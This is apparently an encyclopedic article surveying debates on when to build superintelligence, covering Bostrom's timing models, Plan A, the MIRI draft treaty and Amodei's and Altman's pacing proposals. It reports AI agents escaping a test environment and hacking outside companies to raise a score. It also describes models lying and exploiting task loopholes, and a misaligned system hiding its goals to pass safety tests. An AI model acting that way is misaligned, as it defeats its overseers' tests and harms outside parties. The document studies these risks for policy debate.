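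The solution is a policy of launching early if the system keeps passing tests and waiting if it keeps failing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares this policy with the best fixed pause for someone who starts out knowing equally little. When AGI is available at once and progress in 2c is 5% a year, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. When progress in 2c is 10% a year, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. A fixed pause makes even the safest systems wait the full time, so the decision-maker gains by releasing those sooner, though a few dangerous ones are released too.

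Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, but by less than 4%. He attributes the small gain partly to the tests being infrequent and insensitive, and notes that researchers would also learn from real tests what to fix. Even with testing, the average risk at launch ranges from about 4% to 21%. Passing a test in this model means only that launching is a better bet than waiting, for people who will otherwise die.

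Bostrom's model also assumes that a dangerous system is more likely to fail the test. That might not hold for a system that recognises a test and behaves well until launch. Häggström argues that a misaligned superintelligence might hide both its aims and its intelligence, and that some of Anthropic's own research suggests today's systems are starting to show the awareness of their situation that this would require. He was answering Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had claimed that everyone in the room, and everyone in Washington, would know if AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" existed. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at hiding, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety than in Bostrom's model, and in the worst case it is evidence of danger.

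### Three kinds of pause

In the models, a single decision-maker can pause at will. In practice, someone has to bring about the pause, and Bostrom compares three ways to do it.

The leading developer could pause alone and use its lead to work on safety. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. The pause ends when a competitor catches up, unless the case for caution is so strong that the competitor agrees to stop too. But leads are short. When Bostrom wrote, it was unclear who was ahead, and he measured any lead in "a small number of months". A four-month lead would cover 2a but almost none of 2b.

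Bostrom thinks a longer government moratorium brings more bureaucracy and a greater risk that the work moves to the military or that people inside the government use AI to seize power. Officials can probably lift a moratorium more easily if they introduced it for practical reasons than if a mass movement has made superintelligence itself shameful. A government could instead allow AGI only when it meets safety standards. This might be better in theory, but officials would struggle to write the standards precisely enough.

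An international ban could close the military loophole if it covered every new frontier system and inspectors could verify compliance. It would also be the most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere. The body enforcing it might also become oppressive. If enforcement were weak, work would continue in secret programmes and in the least cooperative countries. Bostrom sees more promise in limited agreements. If American and Chinese projects were equally close to building dangerous systems, neither could stop alone without falling behind, but both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

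He also lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Badly written rules could add paperwork without reducing the danger. Work could move to less scrupulous developers. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A failed campaign might discredit the people who gave the warning, turn the public debate violent, or convince governments that AI is a strategic prize worth racing for.

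Bostrom assigns no probabilities to these possibilities, and many of them apply much more to an early or national pause than to a short one by a leading developer. He discusses them under the heading "Theory of second best", an economics term for the idea that when the ideal is out of reach, a step towards it can make matters worse. The same warning applies to acceleration, but he gives no matching list of ways in which an attempt to speed up AI could go wrong. Such an attempt could provoke rivals at least as easily as a campaign for a pause could.

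Partly because of such complications, Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" only as a possible practical summary for anyone who wants one.

### Häggström's criticism and the LessWrong debate

Häggström does not accept that disclaimer. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for rushing and, when someone objects, reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they postpone, especially if the postponed part might come too late. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly predicted that people would forget the narrow calculation and remember a vague sense that acceleration is good.

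Bostrom replied there that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view, so it was worth finding out what it implies. He conceded that people might well quote the paper in the way the commenter feared. In his defence, the paper states its restriction to the person-affecting view at the start of its conclusion and in its abstract, which Marginal Revolution's blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes. But the sentence in the conclusion that calls surgery the appropriate analogy omits the restriction, so anyone who quotes it alone could make it look like Bostrom's overall verdict.

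Even a modest concern for people who do not yet exist can justify a much longer delay before launch. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the future is not discounted, the initial risk is 20% and safety work lowers it by 10% a year, the best launch date for existing people is about eight months away, when the risk is still 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, as one contributor to the LessWrong discussion proposed, they could wait almost eleven years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

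Bostrom's main calculation measures the length and quality of existing people's lives, but those people may also want their children to live happily or humanity to continue after them. Häggström suspects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom replied to commenters that love for children is a reason to wait but love for parents is a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly cancel out. That reply works only for family members who are alive. He agreed that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in the impersonal analysis, which he had not done.

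Another commenter argued that earlier generations, using the same reasoning, would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This objection shows how much the person-affecting view permits, but it is weaker against Bostrom's actual claim, which requires a real prospect of success, because earlier generations had no technology that offered one.

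Häggström thinks the most serious omission in Bostrom's paper is consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree to superintelligence, though not everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. He finds nothing about this in the paper and calls the attitude elitist. On LessWrong, Bostrom pointed out that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyse the options. He expected the real decision about AI to come from processes that were neither ideal nor fully legitimate, and wanted to know which way people should try to nudge them.

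That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the analogy is still misleading. A heart patient chooses to risk their own life, while a company that launches superintelligence risks the lives of eight billion people, most of whom it has never asked. Those people's interests also differ. Bostrom himself acknowledges that people who are old or ill have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and healthy.

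### If the windfall is small or the pause fails

Even if one accepts Bostrom's moral view, his argument depends on two factual conditions. Researchers must be able to learn a great deal quickly from the real system, and developers must be able to delay deployment during that research.

If the windfall does not come and Phase 2 research lowers the risk by the same 5% a year as research before AGI, getting AGI immediately and pausing for 1.3 years would reduce a 50% risk to 47%, rather than to 26% with the windfall. A year of research after AGI would lower the risk no more than a year of research before it, so nobody would have a safety reason to reach AGI early in order to pause.

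In Bostrom's models with a constant rate of progress, the best wait at an initial risk of 50% is 8.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and 4.4 years if it falls by 1%. At an initial risk of 5%, the best plan at either rate is to launch immediately. Without a windfall, the two halves of his advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", therefore suit different people. Those who think the risk is low still have a reason to hurry but no reason to pause. Those who think it is high may have a reason to wait, but they have no reason to hurry to AGI first.

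If the pause fails, people can be in more danger than if nobody had hurried. In the earlier example, a developer who reaches AGI at once and has to launch immediately faces a 50% risk, compared with 39% for launching without a pause at the normal pace. The 1.3-year pause would need about a 47% chance of holding to bring the risk of early AGI down to 39%. This comparison assumes that a pause at the normal pace would certainly fail. If the pause is equally likely to hold in both cases, early AGI is always more dangerous.

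A shorter pause would still help. A frontrunner with a 3.6-month lead could use that time to complete 2a, which would reduce the risk from 50% to 35%. But the same lead would give it the same proportional reduction if AGI arrived at the normal time.

Acceleration can lower the risk of extinction if it makes a pause much more likely to hold. Altman's claim that a short timeline is easier to coordinate would, if true, be a reason to expect that. But if acceleration narrows the frontrunner's lead or draws in more competitors, it prevents the pause that was supposed to make it safe. Developers would also have to keep their promise to pause at the end, when they would be giving up the most. Anyone who supports acceleration for Bostrom's reasons should want a way to enforce the pause in place before acceleration starts.

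## The case for a long slowdown or a halt

In Bostrom's main example, a developer reaches AGI and then waits 1.3 years before launching it. People in the industry seem to expect much less restraint. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) describes a talk that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave to about a hundred people, about 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked them how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it had fully automated its research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. They typically answered that the company would have a lead of about three months and would give up a third of it. At Bostrom's rates, one month of safety work would lower a 50% risk only to about 45%.

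Advocates of a long slowdown think even 1.3 years would be far too short. They also want governments to agree on the limits before anyone builds AGI, so that the pause does not depend on the winner's goodwill.

### Why haste raises the risk

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. There are several reasons to think this will work badly, or at least slowly, for superintelligence.

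One reason for a long slowdown or a halt is the way developers make AI. Rather than writing a system's behaviour line by line, they use a training process that sets hundreds of billions of numbers, sometimes trillions. Nobody can read from these numbers why the system made a particular choice, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they point out that users can still trick the best models into giving forbidden answers, and that models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. The researchers expect far harder problems to appear only in systems so powerful that people could not recover from a failure.

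Those problems might also stay hidden, so developers would not know to fix them. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo shares Häggström's worry that a clever AI with the wrong goals might conceal them until it no longer had to. A faster schedule makes this danger worse because it gives researchers less time to find ways of judging a system by more than its behaviour.

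Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the other dangers of AI, even wars and engineered pandemics. But if a superintelligence permanently took control away from people, nobody could try again.

Society also needs time to adapt. Kokotajlo expects AIs to think perhaps a hundred times as fast as people, but voters and legislators will think no faster than they do now. He would much prefer AI companies to automate their own jobs last. They are instead starting with those jobs, so their systems could advance far beyond what the public understands while daily life has barely changed.

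How large a risk justifies a halt is partly a moral question. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since people take strict precautions in the nuclear industry against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. According to Qubit, Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that misaligned AI will cause extinction at 10% to 30%. Bostrom could accept these numbers and still recommend an early launch, though he too would wait if a delay made the launch much safer. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much each extra year of delay would reduce the risk.

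### Why a year or two would not be enough

An interviewer asked Kokotajlo why developers could not fix each failure as it appeared. Apart from the problem of hidden failures, Kokotajlo expects delays to add up. Several new kinds of AI may lie between today's systems and superintelligence, each with its own training runs and faults, and developers may repeatedly have to stop, reassess and start again with a different design. Safety features may also add time, just as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car. Kokotajlo thinks developers probably cannot build an aligned superintelligence, one that shares human values, at the maximum possible speed.

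Suppose developers have to stop five times for four months each. That adds up to 20 months, longer than Bostrom's pause, and nobody could know in advance whether five stops would be enough.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), a member of Kokotajlo's team, argues that the slowdown probably has to be international, whereas Anthropic's Dario Amodei seems to think that one within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI to help them. He thinks they need many years, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

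These arguments give us more reason to think three months is too short than to settle on a particular number of years. Kokotajlo calls the difficulty of alignment a big unknown. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking at a hundred times human speed, could do it in a few years. His plan is largely an attempt to create those researchers safely.

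### Plan A: superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026, presents the plan as a story about the years to 2040. In the story, the United States and China make a deal called Plan A in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explain in a launch post, also titled *AI 2040*, that it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. They stress that the story is a recommendation, not a prediction.

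The deal starts with chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so the two governments can order these firms to supply only licensed customers and send inspectors to check. They use customer records to trace chips already sold. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the scenario estimates that the search would account for 98.5% of the total. The governments then move the chips to licensed data centres, where monitoring equipment shows each side what the other is doing. Alexander thinks this equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

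Companies continue to develop AI in these data centres, under a capability limit that both countries raise together. They publish how they train their models, but not the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) or their dealings with customers. Kokotajlo expects this openness to speed up safety research and expose dangerous practices. It would also let other companies and countries catch up, so no single project would control all the most powerful AIs.

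In the mid-2030s the ceiling on AI capabilities stops rising, at the level of AIs that match or beat the best human experts. At first, developers do not assume these AIs are trustworthy, so they keep them in sealed data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and teams of attackers keep testing the defences. Researchers use the expert AIs to develop more honest ones, then put vast numbers of those to work on aligning superintelligence. If alignment remains unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely.

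Life would still change quickly during these years. By 2032–33 the economy is growing by about 85% a year, and governments cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a "citizens' dividend" supports the rest. Alexander imagines a cure for cancer by 2035. If AI short of superintelligence could cure cancer, Bostrom's case for hurrying would be much weaker, since it relies on the lives superintelligence would save.

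Plan A resembles "slow to berth", because in both plans developers stop near human-level AI and use the AI they have to make the next step safe. But the AI Futures Project would also slow progress toward that level. Its pause would last about five years, and the leading developer could not end it alone.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues would halt AI progress much earlier, before any AI could automate AI research. Their draft treaty would keep the halt in place until researchers had solved the critical alignment problems, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council that could later admit other states.

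The draft limits the scale of training, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The draft's upper limit on training is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times what the draft would permit. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

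A limit on computing power would not be enough by itself, because models trained just below it would keep improving as algorithms and data got better. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or help people evade inspection. The coalition would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and listening to whistleblowers. This is a much weaker check than counting chips, since a new algorithm can exist in one person's head.

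Chips are easier to police because they are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would search for them using sales records, electricity consumption and on-site inspections. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10^15 useful operations a second each, they would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Inspectors would at first have physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might show whether they were running an existing model or training a new one.

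Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. They also see some danger of authoritarian abuse, though they think it is smaller than on the present course.

### Prohibitions without an end date

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement among scientists that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement does not explain how to enforce the prohibition, and Scher and colleagues offer their draft as one way to do so.

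Bostrom's standard for launching is much looser. In his testing model, some systems still carry a risk of up to 21% at launch, and scientists who believed a system was that risky would hardly agree that it was safe. The second condition also requires the public consent that Häggström found missing from Bostrom's paper. The statement does not specify who decides whether scientists and the public have agreed. A government eager to build superintelligence might announce a consensus too early, and a small group of determined sceptics might prevent one for decades.

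Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, want a ban with no set end date. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Scher and colleagues quote, argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction if developers built it with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. If that is true, a fixed waiting period would make little sense, because developers might use the same techniques once it ended. The ban could safely end only after researchers had found very different methods or learned far more about how AI works, and nobody knows when that will happen.

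This conclusion holds even if we consider only people alive today. In Bostrom's simplest model, refusing to launch is better for them if the risk is above 97%, and the book's title suggests a risk at least that high. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the facts, their conclusion follows from Bostrom's own values. But their case depends on near-certainty. Someone who puts the risk at 20% may have good reason to support a long slowdown, but would need another argument for an indefinite ban.

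### How the proposals deal with the costs of delay

According to premise 2, delay makes the outcome harder to control because chips and competitors multiply. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that if a deal collapsed after several years, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before.

His remedy is to make the growth in chips reversible. If the deal breaks down, the data centres built since it began are destroyed, so the race restarts roughly where it stopped. Each government could hold a switch that disables its rival's new chips. Each could also build its new data centres in a third country (he suggests Mongolia for the United States and Canada for China), where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war.

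A full halt also needs some way to limit the growth of computing power. Scher and colleagues would track new chips and control exports of the inputs needed to make them. The AI Futures Project also sketched a shutdown, Plan S, in which chip factories keep growing slowly. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A* thought this was a mistake, because several more decades of better and cheaper chips could make the eventual takeoff so fast that the halt would do more harm than good. The commenter would reduce factory capacity and ban research into more efficient chips. If that worked, the world would have less computing power after a long delay than it has today.

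The two detailed proposals disagree about algorithms. Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous research, while Kokotajlo would have companies publish their research, which makes it harder for one project to pull ahead in secret. But another commenter in the same discussion worried that newly published techniques might make existing open-weight models, which anyone can download, dangerously capable. Governments can destroy surplus chips if Plan A fails, but they cannot undo the spread of published research. Restriction is therefore safer if someone may discover how to build superintelligence with few chips, and openness is safer if the greater danger is a secret project with many chips.

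The proposals also differ in how people would use the time. Under Plan A, researchers would soon have expert-level AIs to help them. The draft treaty would prevent anyone from building those AIs. If Kokotajlo is right that people could not solve alignment in a decade without their help, the halt would have to last much longer, which would give secret projects more time to succeed.

The AI Futures Project wants its proposed slowdown to be temporary. Alexander points out that arms-control deals are fragile. Russia suspended its participation in New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed could achieve an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. In time, cheaper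 chips and better algorithms might also let people train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware, where inspectors could not find it. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might remove. Alexander concludes that the delay should last decades at most.

Falling costs thus limit how long a slowdown can last, but they do not show that anyone should build superintelligence now. Goertzel, Pitt and Altman cited this trend as a reason to start early, but it is at least as good a reason to sign an agreement soon. Scher and colleagues warn that verification will become harder as chips spread and the supply chain loosens, and they treat this as a reason to reach an agreement before long.

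### Cheating, and the chance of no deal

All this requires the United States and China to reach an agreement and keep it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo himself sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

He responds to the fear of cheating by arguing that a secret project with smuggled chips would have too few to keep pace with the open projects. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one. This argument is convincing as long as progress depends mainly on computing power. Under Plan A, however, the cheats could read everyone else's research, so a big improvement in algorithms might let them build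 something dangerous well before the decade was up, even if they never overtook the open projects.

Cheating may also be hard to detect in data centres that inspectors can see. The LessWrong post *AI 2040 Is It Actually a Deal* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which each side knows that the other would detect a missile launch. With AI, the warning would have to come from experts who are notorious for disagreeing. The post also criticises the deal for lacking real procedures for making decisions. These gaps are serious because the plan relies on threats to destroy data centres. A government might mistake a permitted experiment for a violation and attack, or argue about a real violation until it was too late.

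Alexander is fairly hopeful that China would sign. He expects its leaders to share many American fears about AI, and an enforced tie would suit them because they are currently behind. The AI Futures Project also wrote short scenarios in which China refuses to sign because the United States will not let it verify American compliance.

Kokotajlo would recommend the deal even if it were unlikely. He told Axios, for its report *First look*, that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that would probably not listen. He expects an American president to panic about AI at some point and hopes that people will already be discussing Plan A by then, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*.

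As a fallback, Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or a full shutdown. Kokotajlo also now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, because they largely build on American progress. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. That may be long enough to begin negotiations, but it is far less than any of these writers think safety research needs.

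If China seems determined to race no matter what the United States offers, Lifland would switch to Plan B. American companies would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead, while the government tried to slow China down. That might include sabotaging Chinese AI projects. Plan B would preserve some of the slowdown, but it could provoke the kind of conflict the deal was meant to prevent.

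## The case for slowing while keeping the lead

Lifland's Plan B is a fallback for when diplomacy has failed. In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI adopted a milder version of the same idea as their first choice, saying that AI should advance more slowly than it could but should not stop. Amodei added that democratic countries must stay ahead while they slow down.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's first essay

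The position took shape after OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment in July 2026 and broke into at least two outside companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the breach rattled even Altman. He said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for its new capabilities.

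On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to control the speed of automated AI development. They feared that companies under intense competitive pressure would keep going just as automated research sped up progress. Willison (2026) found 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

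Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools the workers requested as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. The workers did not ask anyone to use the tools yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the request but would have gone somewhat further.

The "prisoner's dilemma" in Axios' headline explains why they turned to a government. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but if all of them slow down, each keeps its place and has more time for safety work. They may all prefer to slow down together and still keep racing, because none can be sure that the others have slowed.

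In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went beyond the letter and called for slower progress now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

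His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, as some banks do for supervisors from their regulators. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The evaluators address the prisoner's dilemma because they can tell each company whether the others are keeping their promises.

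The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should set voluntary standards without waiting for legislation. He also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to prevent the theft and unauthorised copying of American models. Altman agreed with him that developers needed to pace their work on frontier AI.

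### Why Amodei rejects a full stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people can build AI safely.

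The benefits he has in mind are close to Bostrom's. In the first essay, he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks the danger of building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, and thinks developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

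These are mainly reasons why a stop would be undesirable. Only the rivalry with authoritarian states affects whether a stop is feasible, and a pause that included those states would remove that objection. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that everyone joined. If he would, he disagrees with advocates of a halt mostly about diplomacy; otherwise, he must think the danger is smaller than they do or the benefits more urgent. Mowshowitz suspects the latter, and finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or would notice if it could not.

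Amodei also has to explain why a company worried about the race takes part in it. He argues that a successful company makes good practices spread, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He insists that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which is roughly what the case for acceleration recommends.

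Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic then draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards safety standards that he considers far too low. Amodei himself says that a company behind the leader can still influence the others, though less strongly.

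### Five principles for legislation

The second essay turns the plan into an outline for American law. Its rules would apply to companies whose AI is at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises the five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
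2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed outsiders test each model. Officials can block its training, internal use or release if it poses an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators get roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check what a company actually does.
4. **A speed limit.** When a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, its developer waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency can extend the wait.
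5. **Pacing by capability.** Officials can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

Much of this would apply inside the company before the public sees a model, because a new model could start building its successor there. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says developers have long used AI for mundane tasks such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, an AI might one day build its successor, and that one the next, with no human involvement or understanding. He calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and thinks no company should do it. The wait is meant to set a boundary between such mundane uses and full RSI.

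If Ord is right, self-improvement can run away only when its loops become very short. A 60-day wait would make each loop take at least 60 days, so at most six could fit into a year. But the limit's effectiveness depends on how "significantly greater capabilities" is defined, because a developer who improved a model in many small steps might never have to wait.

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have obeyed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doubts that risk assessments and tests will have enough force, since a company could write its reports to do little more than satisfy the law.

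Lifland supports the first three principles and the power to block a model, though he expects bitter disputes about individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather pursue the fifth principle's aim by capping the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Inspectors can at least count chips, while experts may not yet be able to judge whether a model's safeguards match its abilities.

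### Altman and Brockman's moving limits

Altman and Brockman published a short OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They propose limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

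This is very different from Altman's preference for short timelines in 2023. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which he admits that the idea is not a natural one for him to be excited about, and writes that he loves technological acceleration but loves people more.

Altman and Brockman would limit even a perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. In this respect they go further than Amodei, whose fifth principle lets a developer make a model as capable as it likes, provided the model's safeguards keep up. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future by building it.

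Such limits require a measure of intelligence. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki had published eight days earlier, proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Over a text of *N* tokens that the model has not seen before,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(correct next token).

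A lower score means better predictions. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score converts to the probability that a model typically gives the correct token (strictly, a geometric mean). The scores below come from Pachocki's post and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and the percentages come from applying the formula to them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
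|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which prediction score, and he does not know what to expect at 0.70. Officials who set a limit at that score would not know which dangers lay on either side of it.

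Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki himself lists other weaknesses. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and close to it a tiny gain may mean a big jump in intelligence. The measure also does not capture improvements made after a model's initial training on text, such as teaching it to reason step by step.

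That last weakness could defeat the purpose of a limit. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would barely have reflected the progress in between. OpenAI does propose using other evaluations alongside it. One METR employee, speaking for himself, considered perplexity a much better guide than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using chips more efficiently.

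The proposal is also unfinished. Pachocki did not specify an initial limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he left open which safety milestone would let developers go further and who would verify that they had reached it.

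None of this measures how far an AI exceeds people. Perplexity can show that one model predicts text better than another, but no point on its scale marks human intelligence, and an AI may be far ahead of people in mathematics and behind them elsewhere. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how large the gap should be, but society would first need a way to measure it.

### Is time before AGI worth buying?

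Amodei agrees more with the advocates of acceleration than his conclusion suggests. He too expects the race to continue, wants careful testing at the frontier and thinks safety researchers need real systems to study. He even believes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, and studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Goertzel and Pitt could have made the same argument in 2012.

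Bostrom and Amodei disagree about how much researchers can learn from existing systems. Bostrom expects large gains in safety only once developers have AGI. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

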